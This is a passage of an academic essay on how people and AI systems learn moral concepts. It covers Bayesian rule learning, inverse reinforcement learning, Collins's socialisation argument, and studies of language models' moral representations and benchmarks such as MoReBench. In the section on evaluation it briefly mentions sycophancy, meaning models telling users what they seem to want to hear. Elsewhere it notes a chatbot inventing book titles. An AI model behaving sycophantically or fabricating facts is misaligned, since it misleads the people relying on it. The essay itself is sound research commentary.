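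People needed less evidence than the size principle might suggest. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that people in the earlier study inferred a narrow rule from one violation. In the nursery example, one scolding would shift the odds only from even to 2 to 1, so people probably expect rules to be narrow before they see any evidence. A nativist could say this expectation is inborn. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from the many narrow rules they already know. They tested this by teaching people several rules in succession, and those who had first learned three rules against letting something happen were more likely to think a new rule was of that kind. So experience can change the expectation, though an inborn expectation might be changeable too.

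Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly, by asking whom a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island shared by two groups of creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule." If the rule applied to everyone, four random offenders would all come from a given group about once in 625 tries if that group made up 20% of the population, and about two times in five if it made up 80%. So people who follow the size principle should be more likely to think the rule applies only to the offenders' group when that group is small.

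| Share of islanders in the offenders' group | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Prediction for a learner with no initial leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, but the adults applied the rule to the other group far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues think that people start out leaning towards rules that apply to everyone. They also tested 120 children. Like the adults, seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely to restrict the rule to the offenders' group when that group was small. Most five- and six-year-olds applied it to everybody, whatever the group's size. This counts against the view that children need an inborn tribal bias to learn rules that apply only to some people.

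In all of these experiments, though, people already knew what a rule was, and somebody told them which acts broke it. They were working out how far the rule extended. Bayesian inference can only shift belief among hypotheses the learner can consider, so a learner with no idea of a rule would have no hypotheses about rules to compare. The experiments therefore show how observation can refine a moral concept, but not how anyone could get the idea of wrongness from observation.

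In the 2021 book *Rational rules*, Nichols uses statistical learning to explain much more of morality. According to May, this includes the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so if adults mostly condemn intended harm, the size principle favours the narrower rule, which forbids only intended harm. Nichols also thinks learners use disagreement to decide whether a rule holds everywhere. An Australian child who hears people in films call July a summer month can work out that the seasons depend on where you are, and might reason similarly about whether it is wrong to marry a cousin.

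Nativists can reply that children must learn much more than the scope of simple prohibitions. They also learn that threats and provocation can excuse an act, and that carelessness can be wrong even when nobody gets hurt. May adds that people often wrong each other by failing to do things, such as repay a debt or remember a birthday, so a theory of moral learning must explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. May also objects that the evidence in Nichols's account is mostly what parents or society call a violation, and they can be mistaken. Many Americans became more accepting of gay people because someone they loved came out, not because an authority told them that a rule covered more people than they had thought.

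### Inferring whom people care about

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a model that covers changes of this kind. Its learner can use people's choices as evidence even if nobody labels those choices right or wrong. Suppose a woman gives up an hour to save her cousin three hours, but would not do the same for a stranger. Her choices suggest that she values her cousin's time at least a third as much as her own, and a stranger's time less than a third as much.

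In the model, the value of an outcome to person i is:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

Rᵢ is the person's own welfare and Rⱼ is the welfare of someone else, j. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ measures how much they care about j in particular. In the model, people usually, but not always, choose the option they value more. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer these numbers from their choices.

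Learning a separate αᵢⱼ for every pair of people would take far too long, so the model calculates it mainly from the weights a person gives to a few relationships, such as being family, belonging to the same group, exchanging favours, or simply being human. A learner who has seen a man put his brother first can then predict how the man will treat a sister the learner has never met. The learner also assumes that people in the same group tend to have similar weights, so watching some of them gives evidence about the others.

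Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents and let a learner observe up to 2,000 of their choices, most of them made by its own family and group. The learner quickly inferred what its family and group valued, but its estimates of what outsiders valued remained very uncertain.

Knowing what other people value doesn't make the learner value it too, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two ways for its own weights to change. It can move them closer to those of people it values, starting with a caregiver, or adjust them to fit its feelings about particular people. In their example, someone who loves a saint may adopt the saint's concern for everyone. Someone who loves a sinner has no such values to copy, but may come to care about everyone because no narrower principle would include the person they love. Both kinds of change require an attachment, which the researchers built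 into the simulation. A learner that had no attachments and cared only about itself could learn everyone's values perfectly without adopting any of them.

The model describes how people trade one person's welfare against another's, so it suits harm better than promises. If a woman has promised her help to one of two strangers who need it equally, the formula gives her no extra reason to help that one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that weighing people's welfare is only part of morality.

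### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Researchers have also tried to have machines learn values from real people's behaviour. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function (a way of assigning numbers to situations) that would explain what people did. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) proposes that a machine could use this method to learn a community's moral code, much as a child does. The published version, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests a much narrower idea, that a machine can learn how readily two groups of people help a stranger.

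In one experiment, 190 Americans who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each participant controlled one of two cooks, who made onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen and scored points for their own soups. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further for theirs and kept asking for help. The participant could pass onions across a counter, but this left less time to make their own soup. Participants thought another person controlled the other cook, but a computer did.

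In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The difference between the groups was smaller than the variation within either group, so a player's group poorly predicted that player's generosity.

Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each group. The machine trained on Latino players assigned more value to an onion on the shared counter, and to the other cook holding one. It also valued sharing more, relative to cooking, in six new kitchen layouts without further training. In a different task, where machines could donate money to poorer ones, the machine with the values learned from Latino players donated more often.

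These machines learned a tendency to help from recordings of people playing, without playing with anyone. But the researchers chose which features the machines could learn about and connected the two tasks by hand, so that "the other cook has an onion" became "the other agent has the resource". A person would have to notice that similarity. The method would be harder to use for tact because, if shapelessness is true, designers could not list the non-evaluative features that make an act tactful.

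The players' own behaviour suggests that experience matters as well. In the second round they swapped places with the other cook, who passed onions to half of them, chosen at random. Those who got help shared much more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. They might have shared more because they had received help, or because they had seen that helping was an option. Comparing them with people who only watched someone else get help would have separated the two explanations.

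### What people want and where they go wrong

Anyone who infers values from behaviour must also decide when people are making mistakes. Suppose a man fails to call his mother on her birthday every year. He may love her and forget the date, or he may remember it and want to hurt her.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants. They wrote a person's behaviour π as p(R), where R is what the person wants and p is how they turn wants into actions, including their mistakes. The observer sees only π, which very different combinations of p and R can produce. The same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do, a person who always chooses the worst option by their own standards and wants the opposite, or a person who acts from pure habit and wants nothing. Preferring the simplest explanation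 doesn't solve the problem, because the strange explanations can be at least as simple as the sensible one.

More observation would not help either, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to assume something about how people's choices differ from what they value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people usually choose what they value most, which seems reasonable for sharing onions. The assumption is riskier for morality, where people often fall short of their own standards. An observer who saw a man lie whenever the truth was embarrassing might conclude that he didn't value honesty, though he might be ashamed of every lie.

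Children learn from people who make mistakes, so they must be making useful assumptions about those people. They may be born with some of these assumptions and learn others from experience. Since children are people themselves, they can also guess that others get tired, forget things and give in to temptation as they do. A machine would have to get such assumptions from somewhere else.

### Seeing a situation with different concepts

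Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give an example of a related problem in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know she can walk through it, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way will conclude that she prefers fast food.

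Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the same mistake, because it assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward R together with T̃, the person's simplified picture of how their actions lead to results. If T is the true picture, they show that ignoring this difference can cost the learner up to:

[γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)²] × (the largest difference between T and T̃)

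|R|max is the size of the largest reward, and γ is how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The first part of the formula is 90 times the largest reward if γ is 0.9, and 9,900 times if γ is 0.99. So a small misunderstanding of how someone sees the world can, at worst, cause a very large error when the distant future matters. This is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller.

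Rane and colleagues then compared two programs with 100 people, who watched simulated walkers take routes through mazes. Some walkers didn't notice certain shortcuts. In the hardest case, a walker usually went to the goal they liked less because they could not see a way to the other one. The standard program was confidently wrong about this walker's preference, while the program that also inferred what the walker had noticed got it right. 70% of the people also got it right, and at least 98% were right in each of the three easier cases. However, people had been told in the instructions that some walkers miss the shortcuts, so they did not have to think of this themselves.

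A mistake like the one in the maze example could also happen with a moral concept such as promising. If a woman leaves a party she is enjoying because she promised to drive a colleague to the airport, an observer with no concept of a promise might conclude that she likes driving or is especially fond of the colleague. If she later refuses to drive a closer friend, to whom she has promised nothing, the observer will probably add another preference to explain the refusal. This supports step 4 of the argument for socialising machines, that an agent can attach importance only to things it has concepts of, but it doesn't show that the concept must come from participation. An observer able to consider the idea that some words create obligations might find that it explained both choices better than a list of odd preferences.

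### What taking part adds

A participant can choose which cases to test. A child in the nursery can deliberately stand by in front of a teacher while a friend's book gets wet, whereas someone watching might wait months for that to happen. If the teacher scolds the child for it, the narrow rule is wrong, despite odds of 32 to 1 in its favour. The child also knows how this example was selected, because the child set it up.

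Participants also get corrected, as artificial agents do when others sanction them. A watcher who misunderstands a rule may never find out, because others can't see the mistake and so don't react to it. The watcher can partly make up for this by predicting each verdict before hearing it. That works for common situations, but a participant gets a response to their particular mistake, even an unusual one.

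Asking why a rule exists can be even more useful. *Learning social rules* argues that people understand a rule better when they know its purpose, because they can see where else it should apply. If a child asks why it is wrong to soak a friend's book and the teacher answers, "Because she'll be sad when she finds it ruined," the child can work out that leaving it in the rain is also bad before anyone is scolded for it. The reason supports a wider rule than the statistics did. Asking about purposes can also expose bad rules. The same post mentions laws that gave rights such as voting to men but not women, and argues that it is hard to find a purpose for such rights that would apply only to men.

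Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because a teacher's answer is also behaviour, and the child must still assume that it is sincere. A learner also doesn't always have to ask in person. Other people have asked why promises matter, and a watcher can overhear or read the answers. Participation matters most when nobody has asked the question yet, such as whether a new neighbour minds people dropping in unannounced.

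## What have language models learned about morality from text?

A language model is an extreme case of a learner that observes without participating. Its pretraining covers more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including advice columns, court judgments, novels and arguments about whether someone was rude. If learners can acquire moral concepts only through participation, such a model should misunderstand them, however much text it is trained on.

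### Socialisation that starts too late

The sociologist Harry Collins expects such misunderstandings. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) divides human socialisation into three stages. In the primary stage, a child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts from a family or small tribe. In the secondary stage, schools teach written language and the first technical ideas. In the tertiary stage, universities and apprenticeships teach specialist language and skills. A language model starts with written text, so it enters most of the way through the secondary stage and misses the years in which people acquire their morality.

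Collins thinks those years matter because of how children learn names. When a parent calls a rattle a "rattle" every time, Collins suggests, the child learns that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are true. A child whose parent called the same object "rattle", then "dog", then "mother" would never learn to talk. So learning a language already involves learning to tell the truth, which Collins regards as the first part of a moral sense.

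On this account, a good upbringing has to be narrow. A family protects a child from most of the world's opinions until the child has a settled view of the world, whereas the internet offers every opinion at once. Collins argues that consciousness would not help. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the internet instead of a family. This child would be as conscious as any other but would still fail to form a stable picture of the world.

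Collins uses the theory to explain why ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books he had supposedly written. One did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. He sees human-feedback training as an attempt to socialise the model after the fact, with programmers as substitute parents who train it, for example, to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Parents correct their children too, but Collins thinks their corrections build on a sense of truth and consistency that the child already has. He concludes that a machine with a humanlike moral compass would have to be brought up in a family, and finds it hard to see how any other approach could work.

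Collins admits that the link between naming and truth is speculation, and one deaf man's memories give a reason to doubt it. Deaf children who learn to sign late miss years of consistent naming, but Theophilus d'Estrella remembered having some idea of wrongdoing before he learned any formal language.

Collins's own explanation of why language models write so well raises another problem. He says they can learn fluent English from the internet because nearly everyone who writes there is fluent. But nearly everyone who writes there also calls a dog a dog and treats a broken promise as needing an excuse. People who argue online about whether a politician lied usually agree that lying is bad. Collins himself remarks that basic moral categories seem common to many societies, since workers in Kenya could label offensive text for an American company. If those categories are so widely shared, text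 should convey them about as reliably as it conveys grammar. His argument is more convincing for questions on which writers disagree or many of them try to mislead.

### What people say but do not write down

Collins's earlier work gives another reason to expect that models can learn a lot from text. He has spent 45 years studying physicists who look for gravitational waves, and has twice passed as one of them under questioning. He uses the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk like a specialist without doing the specialist's work. Collins accepts that thorough immersion in a group's language can produce a level of socialisation that such tests cannot distinguish from full socialisation. If so, perhaps someone could learn what promising is by talking to people who make promises, without ever making one.

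However, Collins learned by talking with physicists, who could answer and correct him. He did not take part in their experiments, but a model that reads their papers does not take part in their conversations either. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that this matters because experts form much of their knowledge in spoken discussion within small, closed groups. Collins once sent some of the physicists a paper by a professor who rejected the standard way of detecting the waves. It looked professional, but they decided not to pursue it, for reasons that were mostly not in the paper itself. For example, they had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognised a type of argument that the field had stopped taking seriously.

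Similarly, people may never write down some of what they know about morality. For example, they learn from those around them which complaints are petty, whose disapproval matters, and which official rules nobody expects anyone to follow.

Collins and Thorne also discuss a puzzle that resembles the Monty Hall problem, about a game show with prizes behind doors, but where the usual reasoning does not apply. ChatGPT got it wrong in 2023, and language models were getting it right a year or so later. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to corrections by developers, not to better reasoning. They then invented a new version, on which models and people gave starkly different answers. They expect models to catch up again once people have discussed it.

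Better reasoning would also explain why later models solved the original puzzle. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test new models on versions of the puzzle that nobody has discussed yet. They could test moral reasoning the same way, for instance by asking a model whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one living person to spare five people who are already dead. A model that relied on the many published discussions of trolley problems might say yes.

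If Collins and Thorne are right, models should do well on moral questions that people have written about at length and badly on unwritten expectations. Everyday etiquette is a good test because most people learn it without reading a rule about it.

### Laughing at a job interview

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to produce 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. In 2023, 555 Americans rated these situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated 50 situations, and each situation received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked language models five times to estimate the average American rating for each situation, and averaged the answers.

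GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the average than any of the 555 people did. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation between situations. The people could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still did better than 553 of the people. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models.

| Model | Average error on the 0–9 scale | People it outperformed | People it outperformed when rounded to whole numbers |
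|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a learner without social experience can know nothing reliable about manners. But the comparison favours the models, because they had to predict an average while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of a group rates kissing at the cinema 2 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 4.5, so a model that answers 4.5 is exactly right, while everyone in the group who answers honestly is off by 2.5 points.

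Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is, rather than a personal preference. That is plausible for belching in church, but less so for behaviour that people disagree about. Strimling and colleagues suggest having people predict the average rating too, which would show how much of the models' advantage comes from the difference in task. Even then, a good score would show only that a model can predict how others apply a standard. A person can do this by semantic deference, without understanding the reasons for the standard.

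The models' mistakes are also informative. Three of the four rated reading in church much less appropriate than people did, with estimates from about 2.4 to 4.9, compared with people's rating of about 6.4. The models may have treated it as reading a book during the service, while people may have thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated kissing at the cinema too high, perhaps because films and novels often show it and seldom mention that it annoys people sitting nearby. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually described as a fault, although it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

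When one model rated a situation too high or too low, the others tended to make the same mistake, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. Strimling and colleagues suggest that some social understanding may need more than patterns in text. They call this interpretation speculative, and the shared errors have other possible explanations. The models learned from similar text, so they would share its distortions even if text could in principle teach everything. The prompts were also only a few words long, and a sentence about the hymn book might have corrected the mistake about church. Some errors also shrank in later models. GPT-4.5's largest error was rating waving to a friend in one's own room about 3, when people gave it 7.7, but each of the later models was within about 1.1 points of the human average.

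Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' success to "statistical learning alone", but all four had been trained further after pretraining, including on human feedback. Thousands of human judgements about good and bad answers could have taught them something about manners. Later training can greatly affect how a model performs. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that early systems did so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless, until developers began training models to follow instructions. To find out what models learn from text alone, researchers have to study ones that have only been pretrained.

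### Moral concepts inside a model

A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so its replies may not show what it has learned. Researchers can get around this by examining its internal states. As the model processes a sentence, each layer represents the sentence as thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If sentences about cruelty consistently lie further along some direction in that space than other sentences do, the model represents something that the sentences about cruelty have in common.

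Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in 14 models. These were seven pairs, each consisting of a pretrained model and a version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for care, they took the average position of about 200 scenarios about care and subtracted the average position of other scenarios:

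direction for care = average(care scenarios) − average(comparison scenarios)

They then measured how far along each direction the model placed Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. They used breaches of social convention as a baseline, following Turiel's distinction between convention and morality. The posts differed from the baseline in the expected way for all five foundations in all seven pretrained models. So a model is somewhat sensitive to these moral differences before anyone rates its answers.

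The differences were often small, however, ranging from about 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues report only that, in every case, a labelled post outscored a baseline text more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authority was typically the clearest foundation and loyalty the least clear. These patterns existed before later training, whose effects varied between models. For example, it made care much more distinct in one Llama model but made all five foundations less distinct in a Qwen model of similar size.

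To test whether such directions affect what a model does, Yu and colleagues added one to the model's internal states while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding more of the care direction led the model to give more weight to care in its answers, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The answers changed in proportion to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. This is good evidence that the models use these directions, but weaker evidence of understanding, because a direction for "suffering and hospitals" might produce much the same answers.

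*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reduces this worry by pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. It then trains simple classifiers to tell the two apart from a model's internal states. It uses 40 pairs for each of six foundations, the sixth being liberty. The models had only been pretrained, and the developers of one had published 37 snapshots from early in its training.

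The classifiers were right 51% of the time on the untrained model, which is no better than guessing, 73% after 1,000 training steps, and 97% after 5,000. The six directions were distinct but partly similar, with an average similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammatical number, was 0.013. What the six directions share might be something like "this matters morally", or it might be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences with no moral content, a test that would have separated these two explanations.

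Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as care and authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The directions for the two foundations in a dilemma accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's own direction, though this was nearly three times as much as foundations that were not involved. He concludes that models represent the conflict itself as well as the foundations in it. Because there were only 20 examples of each kind of dilemma, some of the unexplained part may be noise.

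Reblitz-Richardson's models did not organise moral concerns as moral foundations theory does. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together because they hold groups together. In the models, care was most consistently grouped with sanctity. Of the ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth. With only ten possibilities, no ranking could have been statistically significant, so the test does not rule the theory's division out.

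The mismatch, if it is real, could arise even if the models have learned morality well. The theory divides moral concerns largely according to surveys of which ones the same people tend to endorse, while a model's directions reflect which sentences are alike. Care and sanctity may be close in a model because people write about protecting children and protecting shrines in similar words, even if different people feel strongly about each.

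### What text conveys well and badly

None of these studies examined promises or rudeness directly. The closest concept is betrayal, which falls under loyalty. If understanding betrayal requires having trusted someone, loyalty might be especially hard to learn from text, but the evidence for this is thin. Loyalty was the least distinct foundation in Yu's pretrained models, but Reblitz-Richardson's classifiers detected it about as easily as care.

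In 2025 the psychologist Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 ordinary words. The models agreed with people most closely on features unrelated to the senses, such as how emotional a word is, less closely on sensory features, and least on features connected with bodily movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features. The closer agreement on non-sensory features should help with moral words, since "cruel" and "unfair" have much more to do with emotions and relationships than with how things look or feel to the touch.

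Some moral judgements depend on physical details. Whether a hand on the shoulder is kind or threatening depends on its weight, how long it stays there and the look on the other person's face. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites EgoNormia, a 2025 test that used videos filmed from a participant's point of view. The best models available did far worse than people at judging what would be appropriate. The models might have lacked the relevant concepts, but they might also have misread the videos.

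The evidence fits part of what Collins and Thorne predict. Text conveys general, widely shared standards well, even those that few people deliberately write down, because they show up in stories, complaints and jokes. It seems to be worse at conveying physical cues and exceptions that depend on a particular setting. A family's private rules may not appear in text, but a well-mannered person from outside the family would not know them either.

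### The facsimile problem

A language model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem. The best-known moral dilemmas are all over the internet, together with philosophers' discussions of them, so a model's good answer to one may be little more than a paraphrase.

Co-author Joshua May, the philosopher who reviewed Nichols's work on rule learning, explained the argument to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral performance means producing appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them for the reasons that make them appropriate. Many people already prefer an AI's ethical advice to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, but this is evidence only of performance. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

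Haas and colleagues identify two further challenges. First, moral decisions depend on many considerations, and a competent judge has to tell which ones are relevant. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but is usually fine when planning her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Second, standards differ between cultures, so evaluators cannot grade a model that people use all over the world against a single set of correct answers.

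Most existing tests were not designed with these problems in mind. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews existing evaluations and concludes that researchers pay too much attention to whether a model reaches the "right" verdict and too little to how well it reasons. A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, like a person who condemns insider trading because everyone else does. It may also have learned to say what the user seems to want to hear (sycophancy).

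Moral competence can be defined so strictly that no such test would matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, argues that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That is right on this definition, but the definition combines understanding a moral concept with caring about it. A person with strong psychopathic traits who knows what others consider wrong would also count as incompetent. The facsimile problem is about understanding, so it can be studied without deciding whether a model cares about anything.

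### The dispute over MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) uses 1,000 moral dilemmas to test models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy for the project. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. In others an AI system has to decide by itself what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

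For each case, an expert listed at least 20 things that a good analysis should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list. The lists contained 23,018 criteria in total, weighted by importance. A language model then checked which criteria each answer met. Its decisions matched those of human experts fairly well.

On average, the models' written reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Scores barely correlated with performance in mathematics or programming, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same developer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning did not mention that chess players who rely too much on an AI tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in tournaments.

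In another 150 cases, Chiu and colleagues told the models which ethical theory to use. The models met about 65% of the criteria with utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, but 58% with Aristotle's virtue ethics. The researchers suggest that the first two theories may be more common in academic writing. Virtue ethics also relies heavily on thick concepts such as courage and generosity, which are harder to apply by rule, so McDowell's followers would expect roughly this result. But the gap is modest, and some models did very well at virtue ethics.

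Zhu and Lazar think the low scores on *MoReBench* reflect the test more than the models. The experts wrote lists of criteria, while the models wrote essays, and a sensible essay wouldn't mention every criterion. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too. On 100 cases, lists by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of what the experts' lists contained, and those by GPT-5.4 covered 88%. Essays by the same models had met only about 70% of the criteria.

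More than twice as many points also appeared only in the models' lists as only in the experts' lists. Many of these were not strictly moral considerations. The largest group concerned practical wisdom and how to frame the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting steps to take. The experts had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits.

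Finally, Zhu and Lazar looked at how the experts had worded their criteria. The instructions for the test said that each criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without favouring a particular line of argument. By this standard 44% of the criteria were too specific. Zhu and Lazar had them rewritten and scored the essays again.

| Model | Score with the experts' criteria | Score with the rewritten criteria |
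|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (small) | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 69.7 | 89.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were among the strongest models when Zhu and Lazar ran their tests, though newer ones have since appeared. The reanalysis makes a good case that a score of 70 doesn't show incompetence. The original researchers' data support this. They asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 of the cases, and the analyses averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. However, the experts wrote only about 500 words each, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

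It is less clear that the models' moral reasoning is excellent. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and a third model did the marking, so the new standard may suit the way models write. More general criteria are also easier to meet. The small models' scores are the most worrying. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, listed 86% of the experts' points, nearly as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Either moral reasoning hardly improves as models become more capable or, more likely, a long list of standard considerations is enough to do well, as the facsimile problem would lead one to expect. Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

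### Telling understanding from imitation

A better test would change the details of a case and see whether the model's judgement changes when it should. Suppose that Ann has promised to return a neighbour's ladder on Saturday, but would rather go to the seaside. The model's judgement should stay the same if the ladder is red, or if the story begins with a sad paragraph about Ann's cat. But if the neighbour tells her to keep the ladder until spring, he has released her from the promise, and the model should judge the case differently. Its judgement should also change if he needs the ladder on Saturday to mend his roof before a storm, because breaking the promise would then do more harm.

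*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes an automated way to check whether a model picks out the same moral features when morally irrelevant details change. A great advantage of this method is that no expert has to decide which answer is correct. But a program that always replied "keep the promise" would also be perfectly stable, so a full test has to include changes that ought to alter the judgement.

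Models have often failed to ignore irrelevant details. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which emotional distractions changed models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. May mentions models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. People are also swayed by wording and mood, so inconsistency alone cannot show that someone lacks a concept. The evidence would be stronger if models were swayed much more than people are, or by things that would never mislead a person. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2025 study in which models did show stronger versions of some human biases.

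Another useful test is whether a model can identify what matters morally without being told. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise most tests for using ready-made scenarios in which the moral features are obvious. Outside a test, nobody tells Ann that she faces a dilemma about promising. She has to remember the ladder while reading a message about train times. Kilov and colleagues therefore assess whether a model can notice the relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information. According to Zhu and Lazar, models in this research matched or exceeded people under favourable conditions but could still be misled by irrelevant details.

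Cases also have to be new, so Haas and colleagues recommend questions that cannot have appeared in a model's training data and are designed so that familiar answers are wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and very unusual family relationships. A model that matched it to the nearest familiar case would probably reach the wrong conclusion.

Passing all these tests would be strong evidence that a model grasps moral concepts, but researchers could learn more about the role of participation by testing models on an invented practice. They could describe an imaginary village where people make binding agreements by exchanging stones, give a few examples, and then ask both people and models who has been wronged in a series of unusual cases. Neither group would have taken part in the practice, but the people would have made and broken agreements of their own. If models understood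 ordinary promises but kept misjudging stone cases that people got right, that would suggest that experience of real agreements gives people something that reading about them does not. If models did as well as people, defenders of the participation reading would have to explain what that experience is supposed to add.

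## Do artificial agents learn norms by interacting?

Language models are poorly suited to testing whether interaction teaches norms, because their pretraining text already describes so many norms. Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning avoid this problem. They begin without language or even the ability to recognise one another, so anything they learn about norms must come from their simulated society or their designers.

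### A useful taboo and a pointless one

A norm can help people who don't know why it works. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Latin American groups who add a handful of ash when they cook maize. Most can explain this only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal.

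The researchers built a simple video game with a similar problem. Agents move around a grid eating berries of many colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on each berry the agent eats is worth 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which colour was poisonous. Agents can also fire a punishing beam. The agent that fires it loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35.

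Köster and colleagues compared three kinds of society. The first had no taboos. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, and the other agents could see the change but it could not. Any other agent that then hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In the third, eating one harmless berry also made an agent change colour, with the same consequences.

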